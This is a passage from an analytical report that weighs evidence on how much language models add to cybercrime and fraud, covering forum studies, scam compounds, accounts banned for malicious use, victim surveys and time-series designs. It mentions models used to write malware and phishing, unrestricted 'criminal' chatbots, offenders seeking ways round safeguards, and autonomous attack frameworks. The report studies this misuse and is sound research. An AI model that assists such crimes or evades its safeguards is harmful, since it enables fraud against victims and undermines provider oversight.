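Emails reveal little about offenders' other uses of models, such as writing software. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studies these uses with CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. The researchers searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "AI", and kept every discussion thread that contained a match and began in or after November 2022. This gave them 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

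Software sorted the threads into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. Hughes and colleagues never counted more than 100 threads a month in these AI topics. The true number is probably higher, because the software left many threads unsorted, including 43.7% of those on six boards devoted to AI.

Two researchers then read 3,203 threads. They picked 300 at random across forums and dates and another 300 across the topics. An open-weight model selected the other 2,603 as relevant to "vibe coding", or having a model write software from instructions in ordinary language. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions. About a fifth of the model's selections were irrelevant, and most of the rest were about vibe coding because the researchers had asked for that. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model's selections alone would have been "wholly misleading", because other uses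 were far more common in the other samples. Anyone who uses a model to search for evidence of AI crime can run into the same problem.

Hughes and colleagues found much interest in AI on the forums up to the end of 2025, but little disruption of cybercrime. People who could already program saved some time on routine coding, while beginners got more from the ready-made scripts that have circulated for years. Chatbots sold specifically to criminals attracted many requests for free access but hardly any reports of success, and the apparent developers of one admitted that it was just ChatGPT without restrictions. Models caught on mainly in businesses that already depended on automation and earned very little per item, such as filling websites with text to collect advertising money, running fake social media accounts, and some romance scams. Hughes and colleagues think safeguards helped to limit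 adoption, since forum members complained from late 2024 that ways around them were hard to find and soon stopped working.

The researchers later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 threads for the update. From January 2026, forum members adopted coding assistants on a large scale, above all Anthropic's Claude, at about the same time as ordinary programmers did. Members used the assistants mostly for general programming in support of illegal businesses, and beginners complained that getting anything useful still took expertise. A typical poster would announce a finished project and then complain about being unable to make money from it, so the sharp rise in use came without an obvious rise in income.

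The extension added 77,395 threads in seven months, compared with 97,895 in the previous 37 months, so matching threads accumulated about four times as fast. That doesn't mean offenders used models four times as much, because a thread from 2024 can enter the collection if someone mentioned Claude in it in 2026. Forum members also talk about AI for the same reasons as everyone else, including fear of losing their jobs.

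Hughes and colleagues studied what forum members said, and did not try to establish whether anyone had committed an offence with AI. Many of the successes members described came from their day jobs or hobbies. The forums are open to anyone, so the study provides little evidence about invitation-only groups, organised crime or states. Members may also misjudge how much a model helps them, and the most successful have a reason to keep quiet.

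Hughes and colleagues reply that if models gave criminals a real advantage, somebody on the forums would be selling tools or guides based on it, and they found almost no such market. This is a good argument about specialised products like malware, but it is less convincing about tasks that an ordinary subscription can handle, because nobody needs to buy help with those from another criminal. When forum members asked for bots that could browse websites in a human-like way, for example, others generally told them to use the mainstream AI companies' products.

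Reported use is highest in organised fraud, which the forum data mostly doesn't cover. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues studied scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where crime syndicates hold trafficked people and force them to commit fraud. Workers spend weeks building an online friendship or romance with a victim, and managers then steer the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 115 low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 people in more senior roles, including managers, money launderers and AI specialists. They concluded that scam organisations already use language models widely.

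Frank on Fraud's *Every Scammer in the Compound Now Uses ChatGPT* reports that every scammer interviewed from late 2024 through 2025 used AI in daily work. They used it to polish drafts, translate messages and write replies that took account of the earlier conversation. This 100% rate applies only to the later interviews, not to all 145 insiders, and it counts a worker who translates a few messages a day the same as one who leaves whole conversations to a model.

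The interviewees were not a random sample. Gressel and colleagues found them through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and interviewed only people who were physically safe and well enough to take part. The sample probably under-represents compounds that few people escape from. Workers in the same compound also tend to follow the same orders, so 20 interviews from one compound may reflect one manager's decision to buy subscriptions. But if use were rare, the selection effect would have to be extreme for 100% of interviewees to report it.

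The study also reports that 87% of scam labour consists of conversational tasks that a model could take over. That figure comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar and does not show how much of this work syndicates have automated. Without a model, many workers would have used a script. One survivor recalled that "we just had to copy and paste". Models may add more harm through translation, since a worker who knows only Mandarin would otherwise have needed older, clumsier translation software to keep up a romance in Portuguese for weeks.

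### Accounts that a provider has banned

Providers of hosted models can see directly how people use them. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, reviewed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Of these accounts, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network.

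Everyone in the dataset used a model, so we can't use it to estimate what share of attackers do. Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts from a larger number of banned ones because these had enough detail to identify the techniques. This probably favours more active accounts, which would raise the average number of techniques per account. The dataset excludes offenders who used another company's model, ran an open-weight one or escaped detection. A request for malware doesn't show that the malware worked or that anyone used it, unless an investigator can link the account to a crime.

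These limits help explain an apparent conflict with the forum study. Hughes and colleagues found no credible accounts of models meaningfully improving malware, while hundreds of Anthropic's banned users were asking for that kind of help. Both findings can be correct if most of the requests came from people who don't post on open forums, or if the results were no better than the ready-made alternatives.

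Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of ratings for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second. They see this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

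The ratio of riskier to low-risk accounts rose from 33.5/66.5 to 56.1/43.9, a factor of 2.5. For better detection alone to explain this increase, riskier accounts would have had to become 2.5 times as likely to enter the dataset, relative to low-risk ones. That is a large change for one year but not an impossible one for a company concentrating on its most dangerous users. More capable models could also raise the scores without any change in the users, because the model's contribution is part of the score.

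### What ransomware victims believe

CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (October 2026) makes a much-simplified claim about ransomware. The 84% figure comes from Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*, an annual survey by a company that sells protection for login systems. The survey sampled 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, according to *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026).

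"Linked" here means that a respondent said attackers had exploited AI in some way. Semperis writes that "84% of attacks" did so, but the figure is a share of victims, and 69% of the organisations had suffered more than one successful attack in the previous year. A company that reports four attacks and suspects AI in only one still counts as an AI-linked victim. The opening sentence of the CBS report is more accurate than the headline, since it refers to attacks "experienced by 84% of surveyed victims".

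The 84% also seems to combine attacks that used AI with attacks on the victim's own AI. In the same survey, 40% of respondents said they had been victims of an AI-based attack, and 44% said attackers had exploited AI agents or systems belonging to the respondents. The headline figure is probably the sum of these two. If so, the AI belonged to the victim in more than half of the AI-linked cases. A criminal who breaks in through a company's poorly secured AI assistant doesn't need a model of their own, so such a case isn't evidence of how much offenders use models.

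Like the FBI's AI label, the 40% figure depends on what victims can notice. Security staff may also find it easier to blame an advanced AI attack than to admit they forgot to install an update. And the survey covers only organisations where an attack succeeded, so if AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, the figure overstates AI's share of all attempts.

In another survey, 65% of ransomware victims told the security company Proofpoint that AI had made the attack more effective (Infosecurity Magazine, *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, 2026). But victims can only guess how effective the attack would have been without AI.

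### From usage share to extra volume

Even a perfect usage share would not give the effect of access. Suppose offenders send N emails in a month and make a share s of them with a model. Suppose also that a fraction a of those model-made emails is additional, meaning that nobody would have sent them, or a substitute for them, without a model. Then saN emails are additional, and without models there would have been N(1 − sa). Access therefore raises volume by the factor

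N / (N(1 − sa)) = 1 / (1 − sa)

The product sa is the attributable fraction for emails. The table applies the formula to the two shares that Hao and colleagues estimated.

| Fraction of model-made emails that is additional (a) | Rise in spam (s = 0.51) | Rise in business email compromise (s = 0.14) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 0.25 | 15% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 8% |
| 1 | 104% | 16% |

The 51% figure is therefore consistent with language models having no effect on the amount of spam or doubling it. The value of a is close to zero if spammers switched from their own templates to a model, and higher if models let new people start sending spam or let existing spammers run campaigns in languages they don't know. The evidence of polishing suggests that a is low for at least some of the emails.

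A low usage share, s, is more informative than a high one because it limits how large the effect can be. If models wrote exactly 14% of business fraud emails, they could not have raised the number of these emails by more than 16%. Since 14% is a lower limit, the real maximum is somewhat higher. For the scam workers, s is 1 and the factor becomes 1 / (1 − a), which has no maximum. We know a isn't 1, since syndicates ran these scams before ChatGPT existed, but the usage share alone doesn't rule out values as different as 0.1 and 0.9.

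The formula also assumes that model-made emails don't change how many emails people write by hand. Suppose a model wrote 510 of 1,000 emails, and half of those 510 are additional. Without models there would have been 745 emails, so the rise is 34%. But suppose the new spam also led providers to improve their filters, and some spammers who would have sent another 100 handwritten emails gave up. The total without models would then have been 845, and the rise is only 18%. Hughes and colleagues found complaints of this kind on the forums, where people who earn advertising money from low-quality websites blamed Google's AI summaries for taking their visitors.

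### Changes in how victims respond

An email that would have been sent anyway can still do more harm if a model makes it more convincing. Let k be the response rate for model-made emails divided by the rate for the emails that offenders would otherwise have written. With models, the number of responses is proportional to (1 − s) + sk. Without them, it is proportional to 1 − sa. Access therefore multiplies responses by

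(1 − s + sk) / (1 − sa)

With s at 0.51, this gives the following increases in the number of people who respond.

| Additional fraction (a) | Same response rate (k = 1) | Half as high again (k = 1.5) | Three times as high (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 26% | 102% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 68% | 171% |
| 1 | 104% | 156% | 312% |

If model-written emails had triple the response rate of other emails but didn't increase the total number sent, responses would roughly double. Responses would rise by about as much if every model-written email were additional and had the same response rate as the others. A researcher would miss the first effect by counting only emails and the second by measuring only response rates.

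Experiments give some idea of k, although they are run by researchers rather than criminals. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, which had 7,700 participants, software searched the web for information about each person, and a model used it to write a personalised email. These emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing emails. The increase was similar whether people or models had written the generic emails, so it seems to come more from the personal details than from the model's prose. Most spam is generic, and Hao found that attackers mainly used models to improve their wording, so it would be a mistake to apply a k of 3 to the whole 51%.

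The answer also depends on who would have written the email otherwise. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a response rate of 54% for targeted emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated ones and 56% when a person helped the model. So k is about 1 compared with an expert, but it would be higher for an offender who writes badly or couldn't afford an expert. The paper also estimates that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable, which would mainly affect a by giving people a reason to send more emails. In a test of 381 emails, a model detected phishing with 97% accuracy, so defenders' access to models could reduce the number of phishing emails that reach people.

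For long conversations, the evidence comes from a small trial by Gressel and colleagues. They had 22 people chat for a week with a human operator and a language model, and told them that both were human. Participants trusted the model more, and 46% complied with its final request, compared with 18% for the human. According to Frank on Fraud, the request was to install an app. If all 22 received both requests, about ten people complied with the model and four with the human. With numbers this small, the true ratio between the compliance rates could be well below or above 2.5. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than sending one's savings to a stranger, and the human operators were not professional fraudsters with quotas to meet.

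Language models can also change the response rate for messages written without them. Some romance scammers in the forum study complained that victims had become more suspicious because they expected to be talking to a bot, and that some potential victims now preferred an AI companion to a stranger online. If that is common, language models reduce the income from non-automated fraud while increasing the amount of automated fraud. The formula above omits this effect because it holds the response rate for human-written messages fixed.

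### Where the additional fraction could come from

None of these studies measures a. Asking offenders might help, since a scam worker can say how many conversations they managed before and after their manager introduced ChatGPT, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. Another option is to work backwards from volume. If access to models multiplied the total number of emails by a factor g, rearranging the formula gives

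a = (1 − 1/g) / s

With s at 0.51, a 20% rise in spam would mean that about a third of the model-made emails were additional, and a 5% rise would mean that about 9% of them were.

Estimating g is difficult because g includes only the growth that models caused, while the amount of spam also depends on filters, police action and the price of sending it. Barracuda's *How AI and phishing-as-a-service are changing the email threat landscape* (2026) reports that one in three of the more than 3.1 billion emails it analysed from January 2026 was malicious or unwanted. To estimate g from figures like this, a researcher would need comparable counts from before the models came out and a defensible estimate of what the count would have been without them.

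## Comparing harm before and after a model release

The simplest way to estimate what a count of harms would have been without language models is to extend its earlier trend. An interrupted time series does this from the known date of an event and treats the gap between the extended trend and the actual count as the event's effect. Health researchers often use this design when a policy starts everywhere on the same day and leaves no unaffected group for comparison, which is also the problem with the public release of a chatbot.

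### The equation and its assumptions

For weekly data, the usual equation is

Y = b0 + b1 × time + b2 × release + b3 × time since release + error

Y is the number of reports in a week. Time counts the weeks from the start of the data. Release is 0 before the model comes out and 1 afterwards. Time since release is 0 until the release and counts the weeks from then on. The coefficient b0 is the level at the start, b1 is the weekly growth before the release, b2 is the jump at the release, and b3 is the change in weekly growth afterwards. The error is the week-to-week variation around the lines.

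Suppose a website receives 1,000 scam reports in its first week, and the number grows by 5 a week for 50 weeks until a model comes out. The number then jumps by 100 and grows by 8 a week. Here b0 is 1,000, b1 is 5, b2 is 100, and b3, the change in weekly growth, is 3. Twenty weeks after the release, the old trend would have reached 1,350, while the actual count is 1,510. The estimated effect that week is the difference of 160 reports, which equals b2 + 20 × b3.

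This estimate is right only if the old trend would have continued in a straight line and nothing else changed the count around the release date. The effect of any other change around that time, such as a change in the reporting rate, becomes part of b2 or b3.

If offenders adopt a model gradually, the harm it adds should also grow gradually, so b2 should be close to zero and b3 should be positive. A large b2 with no increase in growth would fit an event that changed everyone's behaviour at once.

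### ChatGPT's release and two lists of abuse reports

A team of information-systems researchers applied this design to ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, using the crowd-sourced lists AbuseIPDB and Chainabuse. From AbuseIPDB they took 464,190,074 reports of malicious internet addresses, filed between January 2022 and October 2023. The site publishes data for only the most recent 30 days, so they recovered the older figures from archived copies of its pages. From Chainabuse they took 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams, filed between January 2021 and October 2023.

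| | AbuseIPDB, reports per week | Chainabuse, reports per week |
|---|---|---|
| Level at the start (b0) | 3,931,000 | 529 |
| Weekly growth before the release (b1) | 14,110 | 4.2 |
| Jump at the release (b2) | 1,120,000 | 722 |
| 95% interval for the jump | 625,000 to 1,610,000 | 416 to 1,028 |
| Change in weekly growth (b3) | −16,670 | 10.2 |
| 95% interval for the change in growth | −35,300 to 1,961 | 0.3 to 20.1 |

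ChatGPT came out about 48 weeks into the AbuseIPDB data, when the earlier trend had reached 4.6 million reports a week, so the jump was about 24%. For Chainabuse the trend had reached about 950, and the jump was about 76%. Both jumps are too large to be chance variation around a straight line. The researchers conclude that the results support their hypothesis that public access to generative AI increases cybercrime. They warn, however, that observational data can miss confounders and that readers should interpret causality with caution.

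After the release, Chainabuse reports climbed by about 10 a week more than before, and by October 2023 they were roughly double the extended trend. On AbuseIPDB, weekly growth fell by 16,670, from 14,110 to slightly below zero. The researchers call this change trivial because 16,670 is small compared with 1.12 million, but the reduction applies every week and adds up to 800,000 over 48 weeks. If the coefficients are taken at face value, the excess shrank from 24% above trend to about 6% by the end of the data, in a year when many more people started using language models. The researchers suggest that people had become more alert to AI-driven scams and that security software had improved. The change may also not be real, since its interval includes zero.

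The Chainabuse figures are also inconsistent. Fitting this equation by ordinary least squares should make the fitted weekly values add up to the actual total. The AbuseIPDB values do, to within about 2%, but the Chainabuse values add up to only about 164,000, not 281,115, so the model seems to have been fitted to only part of the data. If the missing reports are spread unevenly over time, the jump for the full list could be larger or smaller than 722.

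### Other explanations for the jumps

The timing is the first reason to doubt that ChatGPT caused the jumps. Few offenders could have built a new chatbot into their work within days, and evidence from later years points to slow adoption. In Hao and colleagues' email study, the share of model-written messages grew steadily after the release. Hughes and colleagues found that even by the end of 2025, AI had caused little disruption on the cybercrime forums they studied. *Back to the Hype*, a review of criminal markets by the security company TrendAI, reports that offenders adopt AI more slowly than legitimate businesses do.

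However, b2 can be large even if reports didn't jump in the first week. The equation fits one straight line to the weeks before the release and another to the weeks after, and b2 is the gap between the two lines on the release date. If reports actually rose a month or two later, b2 would still be positive, and ChatGPT would be a more plausible cause than if they had risen immediately.

An increase before the release would produce a positive b2 too. For example, a list's weekly reports might stay level except for a single step up of 1.64 million, four weeks before ChatGPT came out. Those four weeks would tilt the fitted line before the release upwards, and the line after it would be flat. Fitting the equation to this example gives growth of about 15,700 a week before the release, a jump of 1.12 million and a change in growth of about −15,700. The published AbuseIPDB coefficients are 14,110,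 1.12 million and −16,670. Coefficients like these can therefore come from an event that ChatGPT could not have caused. The match doesn't show that the real increase came early, since other patterns could give similar numbers.

Researchers can test for this by refitting the equation with false release dates, one for each week of 2022. If a date in early November fits the data better than 30 November, ChatGPT is probably not the explanation. The team's published checks do not include this test.

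The AbuseIPDB data also run only from January 2022 to October 2023, so their one December comes right after ChatGPT's release. If attacks or reports rise every December, when people do a lot of online shopping, the estimated effect of ChatGPT will include part of that rise. The Chainabuse estimate is less vulnerable to this problem because its data include an earlier December.

More reporting is another possible cause. Network administrators can set their security systems to report to AbuseIPDB automatically, and a few large networks that switched this on might account for much of the jump of 1.12 million a week (160,000 a day). The list also doesn't count attacks. One attacker can use thousands of addresses, so a change in how attackers spread their traffic could raise the total without adding a victim. On sites where people report cryptocurrency scams, reporters may choose the wrong category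 or even file false reports, so a change in who reports can also change what the numbers mean.

FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT's release. Its customers wanted their money back, which made them good targets for anyone offering to recover it for a fee. The news could also have led people to report older losses. The effects of two events this close together are hard to separate in a weekly series, particularly if both build up over several weeks.

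These explanations are hard to rule out with a single series for each kind of crime. A negative control outcome or a less exposed comparison group would help, because a general rise in reporting should appear there too, but the study has neither. Although it uses two lists, both could have gained reporters at about the same time, and the researchers expected ChatGPT to raise the numbers on both.

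### What the robustness checks answer

The researchers repeated the analysis with an ARIMA model, which accounts for correlation between neighbouring weeks. If one week has unusually many reports, the next probably will too, perhaps because the same attack is still going on. Ordinary regression treats the weeks as independent and so understates the uncertainty. In the AbuseIPDB data, the correlation between one week's error and the next is about 0.60. For estimating an average, 95 weeks with that correlation provide about as much information as 24 independent weeks.

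The estimated jump stays at 1.12 million in the ARIMA model, with a wider interval of 518,000 to 1.72 million. The interval for the earlier weekly growth widens much more, to between −16,600 and 44,900. An error of 30,000 a week in that trend would add up to more than 1.4 million reports a week by October 2023, larger than the estimated jump. We can therefore learn little from the data about how long any excess lasted.

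For Chainabuse, the researchers also controlled for the price of Bitcoin, because high prices attract both scammers and inexperienced investors. With this control, the estimated jump is 700 reports a week, with an interval of 58 to 1,342. The estimated later climb is 13.6 a week, but it is no longer statistically significant because its interval is about −10 to 37. The researchers write that their findings remain significant, but this is true only of the jump. Their summary of the study still describes sustained growth in scam reports.

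These checks make it unlikely that ordinary week-to-week variation explains the jumps, or that Bitcoin's price explains the one on Chainabuse. They don't rule out other events in late 2022, because the ARIMA models use the same lists and release date. Adding the Bitcoin price doesn't remove the effect of FTX's collapse either, because the equation assumes that a given change in price always has the same effect on reports. The collapse of an exchange can create victims and publicity that an ordinary fall in price would not. A more useful check would count only reports from people and networks that were active on the lists well before November 2022. If a jump disappeared, new reporters would be its likely cause.

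This design can work well when an event has an immediate and specific effect. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu (2025) used it to study a police operation against paid services that flood websites with traffic until the sites stop working. Police took the services offline on known dates and customers lost access at once, so one would expect a sudden fall in attacks. Vu found that the effect had a half-life of six weeks, and used several datasets, so a change in any one of them is less likely to explain the result. By contrast, people could start using ChatGPT whenever they liked after its release, so there is no comparable reason to expect a sudden change.

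### Phishing counts and the opposite conclusion

Other researchers doubt that ChatGPT had much effect on phishing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that phishing complaints to the FBI were flat in 2023. They also cite the Anti-Phishing Working Group's count, which rose gradually until March 2023, dropped when the free domain provider Freenom closed, and was roughly stable after that.

The closure of Freenom had an obvious effect on phishing. If we didn't know about it and fitted the interrupted time series equation to the group's count, with ChatGPT's release as the event, we would probably conclude that ChatGPT reduced phishing, because the line after the release would lie mostly below the earlier rising trend. The jump on AbuseIPDB could have an equally mundane cause that nobody has identified.

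The flat counts are also weak evidence that models made no difference. If models wrote 14% of business fraud emails by April 2025, they added at most 16% to the total, or about half a percent a month since ChatGPT's release. Annual complaint totals vary far too much to reveal an effect of that size.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda mention another reason models might have changed little. The security researcher Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that some scammers write obviously suspicious emails on purpose. Anyone who still answers is probably gullible enough to send money, so the scammer wastes less time on people who will back out later. A scammer with this strategy would gain nothing from more polished prose. The argument applies best to scams that require a long conversation, and much less to a fake login page that steals a password in seconds.

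At the other extreme, a security vendor claims that phishing emails have risen by 1,265% since ChatGPT's release, to 13.65 times the earlier number. For model-written emails to account for the whole rise, they would have to make up at least 93% of the total (1 − 1/13.65), and nearly all of them would have to be emails that nobody would have sent otherwise. Hao and colleagues' lower limits, even the 51% for spam, are far below that, and their detectors would have to have missed a very large number of model-written emails for the true share to reach 93%.

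A vendor's count of phishing emails can grow for several reasons at once. Suppose a company triples its number of customers, its software detects twice the share of phishing emails, and the amount of phishing sent to each customer rises by a factor of 2.3. The company will detect almost 14 times as many phishing emails, although most of the growth comes from its own sales and software. Even the 2.3-fold rise in phishing per customer could have causes other than language models.

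Some papers treat the effect as established without testing it. In *Send to which account?*, Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025) note that American consumers reported 25% more fraud losses in 2024 than in 2023, and write that generative AI has "significantly amplified" phishing. Their study tests whether a model posing as a victim can get scammers to reveal their bank accounts, so the statement about phishing is background and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

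The jump on the abuse lists, the flat phishing complaints and the vendor's huge increase contradict one another, but all three come from comparing one organisation's counts before and after ChatGPT's release. Each comparison assumes that nothing else would have changed the count. Choosing the result with the most careful statistics would not solve this problem, because that result would still depend on the same assumption.

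### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Japan had a much larger jump in October 2026. Its Personal Information Protection Commission requires companies to report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports 2,094 incidents between 1 April and 16 October, 830 of them in the last 16 days. *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* (Jiji Press, 2026) gives the counts for July, August and September, which leaves 514 incidents for April to June.

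| Period in 2026 | Reports of unauthorised access | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | 514 | 5.6 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about five times the rate in September and nine times the rate in spring, or about eight times if each spring month is counted at its upper limit of 200 reports. Reports were already increasing before October, so it is fairer to compare October with a continuation of that trend than with spring. Reports grew by 29% between August and September, and another 29% increase in October would have meant about 200 reports in the first 16 days. The actual number was four times that, although three months of modest growth are a weak basis for any forecast.

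*Double Trouble* reports that many of these breaches are thought to involve AI tools, but the published figures don't include a count of those that do. The commission's data therefore show when companies reported breaches, but any evidence of language models' role has to come from another source.

One attack on a supplier could have produced many of the reports. If 600 companies store customer data with the same cloud provider and a criminal breaks into it once, all 600 may have to notify the commission. *Double Trouble* notes that such incidents are becoming more common. The excess over the extended trend is about 630 reports, so a few such attacks could account for all of it. Of the 830 reports in October, 588 concerned fewer than 100,000 people each. These smaller reports could come from an attack on one provider with many small customers, or from an automated tool attacking many small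 companies.

Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) names organizations that came forward in the last days of October, including a discount chain, a video game publisher, a university, a restaurant operator and an airline. It would be surprising if one supplier served them all. They made their announcements after the commission's count ended, so we can't learn much from them about the 830.

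Changes in reporting are a less convincing explanation for the whole increase. If breaches had continued at September's daily rate and companies had only reported more of them, the reporting rate would have had to rise by a factor of 5.1. Since that rate can't exceed 100%, companies would have to have been reporting fewer than 20% of breaches in September, despite a legal duty to report them. This is conceivable, because many companies never notice a break-in, but something would then have had to make them notice many more within a short time.

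Publicity could explain some of the rise in reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*, reported on 12 October that the ruling party was describing "a state of emergency in cyber space". Worried managers may have had their systems checked, found old intrusions and reported them within days, so that a break-in from July would appear in the October count. But the article appeared only four days before the count ended, and the party was reacting to leaks that were already known. Daily counts would show whether reports had risen before the publicity. Counts by date of intrusion would be better still, since they would separate new attacks from old ones that companies had just discovered.

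None of the news reports mentions a change in Japan's reporting rules, but the commission published preliminary statistics for the first time, and some early reports may turn out to be false alarms. The preliminary figures are therefore risky to compare with the previous fiscal year's total of 1,256 incidents, which may have gone through more checks. It is safer to compare September with October because both figures come from the same preliminary data.

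South Korea also had a wave of attacks in the same weeks, according to Sim and Teo (2026) in *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*. An attack tool available in both countries could explain this, as could a flaw in software that companies in both countries use. New reporting habits among Japanese companies wouldn't explain the South Korean attacks, nor would a breach at a supplier with only Japanese customers.

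New software flaws seem a weaker candidate than they first did. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that maintainers of the Linux kernel fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Attackers can use each published fix to find weaknesses in unpatched systems. But British officials said on 3 November that they had not seen attackers exploit flaws at a correspondingly higher rate. They had taken much the same view in September, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

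A burst of new flaws can also be a result of language model access. If attackers used a model to find a flaw and then broke into 300 companies through it, the flaw is part of how access to the model caused harm, and adjusting for the number of new flaws would remove that part of the effect. If a human researcher found the flaw and attackers exploited it with older software, the flaw is a confounder. An analyst can't distinguish these cases from a breach count alone, because it doesn't include who found the flaw or how.

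Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then announced on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but it did not give a number. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), organisations in several sectors reported attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a language model plan and run an attack with little supervision. The agency blamed the spread of these programs, along with cheap open models and resellers who illegally sell access to hosted ones.

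This seems to conflict with what its officials said three weeks earlier, but the two statements may be about different things. The earlier one was about attackers exploiting the growing number of newly discovered flaws, while the agency said in late November that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Attackers could have been using AI to find forgotten passwords and badly protected systems that had been there for years. Investigators may also have learned in November to recognise the traces of these programs and then reclassified attacks from September, which would raise the number of known AI-assisted attacks even if the total stayed the same.

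The British agency noted that the frameworks are noisy and easy to detect because they try so many things so quickly. This helps defenders but makes changes in harm harder to measure. Suppose companies notice 20% of break-ins by humans and 60% of break-ins by software. If every attacker switched to the software and the number of break-ins stayed the same, known break-ins would triple. Some of the increase in Japan could have happened this way, if models changed the reporting rate as well as the amount of crime.

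The American evidence consists mainly of warnings. In a notice on 5 December, the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world "since at least October 2026". *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the notice named no victims, and that the federal cybersecurity agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Such a notice is evidence that these attacks happen, but without a count or an earlier period for comparison, it can't be used to estimate how much they have increased. The FBI also now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", on the Trump administration's instructions. A search of official records for the old term will therefore find fewer AI cases after the change, even if the number of attacks has not fallen.

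Much of the FBI's concern is about ARTEX, an open-source program for testing a network's defences with AI. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that ARTEX came out in July, that criminals were misusing it by August at the latest, and that the code-sharing site GitHub removed it on 8 October. A search of internet scans from June to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and professional testers, so the number of criminal users is unknown.

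The timing fits a causal explanation better than it did for ChatGPT in 2022, because there is direct evidence of criminal use before the jump. But only 831 of the panels, about 10%, had appeared by the time GitHub removed the program, when Japan's surge was probably already under way. A few hundred busy attackers could have caused the surge, or other programs may have mattered more. Models, attack programs and patches also appeared throughout the year, so an analyst who looks for a starting date after seeing the October figures can almost always find one that fits.

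Later data should help to separate the explanations. A breach at one supplier would produce a burst of reports that fades once its customers have filed them, and a panic about old intrusions should also die down. If ARTEX was the main cause, reports should have kept rising in late October and November, because nine-tenths of the control panels appeared in that period. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI has published 102 internet addresses and a set of technical traces that ARTEX leaves behind. Investigators could check a random sample of the 830 Japanese cases against them to estimate the minimum share of breaches that involved the program. This check would not show how many of those companies an attacker would have breached without ARTEX.

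## Difference-in-differences: comparing more and less exposed groups

A single series of counts can't separate the effect of a model's release from the effects of other events at the same time. A second series can help if those events changed both series alike and access to the model affected mainly one of them. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the less exposed group from the change in the more exposed one, so the effect of a December shopping rush that raises both counts equally cancels out.

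As of December 2026, no difference-in-differences study of language models and crime appears to have been published. *Unintentional Consequences* (2025), the study of ChatGPT's release and the two abuse lists, only compares the periods before and after the release. Hughes and colleagues removed forum threads from before November 2022, so their collection has no earlier period for comparison. The best evidence on how the design would perform comes from studies of other technologies and of language models' effects on legal activities.

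### Two groups and two periods

Call the more exposed group E and the less exposed group L, and let 0 and 1 stand for the periods before and after the release. The estimate is

D = (E1 − E0) − (L1 − L0)

Each group's change has two parts. Let u be the change that would have happened without access, and m the harm that access added. Then E1 − E0 is uE + mE, L1 − L0 is uL + mL, and

D = mE − mL + (uE − uL)

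Parallel trends is the assumption that uE equals uL, which means that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the model, even if they started at different levels. If parallel trends holds and access added no harm in the less exposed group, mL is zero and D equals mE, the marginal contribution of access in the more exposed group. Researchers can't check parallel trends directly because they can't observe uE, the change the more exposed group would have had without the model.

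The meaning of "alike" matters a great deal here. Suppose few foreign fraudsters could write a certain language, and models then learned to write it well. The comparison is English, which fraudsters could already write.

| Recorded scams (invented) | Year before | Year after | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formerly protected language | 100 | 180 | 80 | 80% |
| English | 200 | 260 | 60 | 30% |

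The same data give different estimates of the effect depending on how the two counts would have grown without models. If both would have risen by the same number, scams in the protected language would have reached 160, so access added 20. If both would have risen by the same percentage, scams in the protected language would have reached 130, so access added 50.

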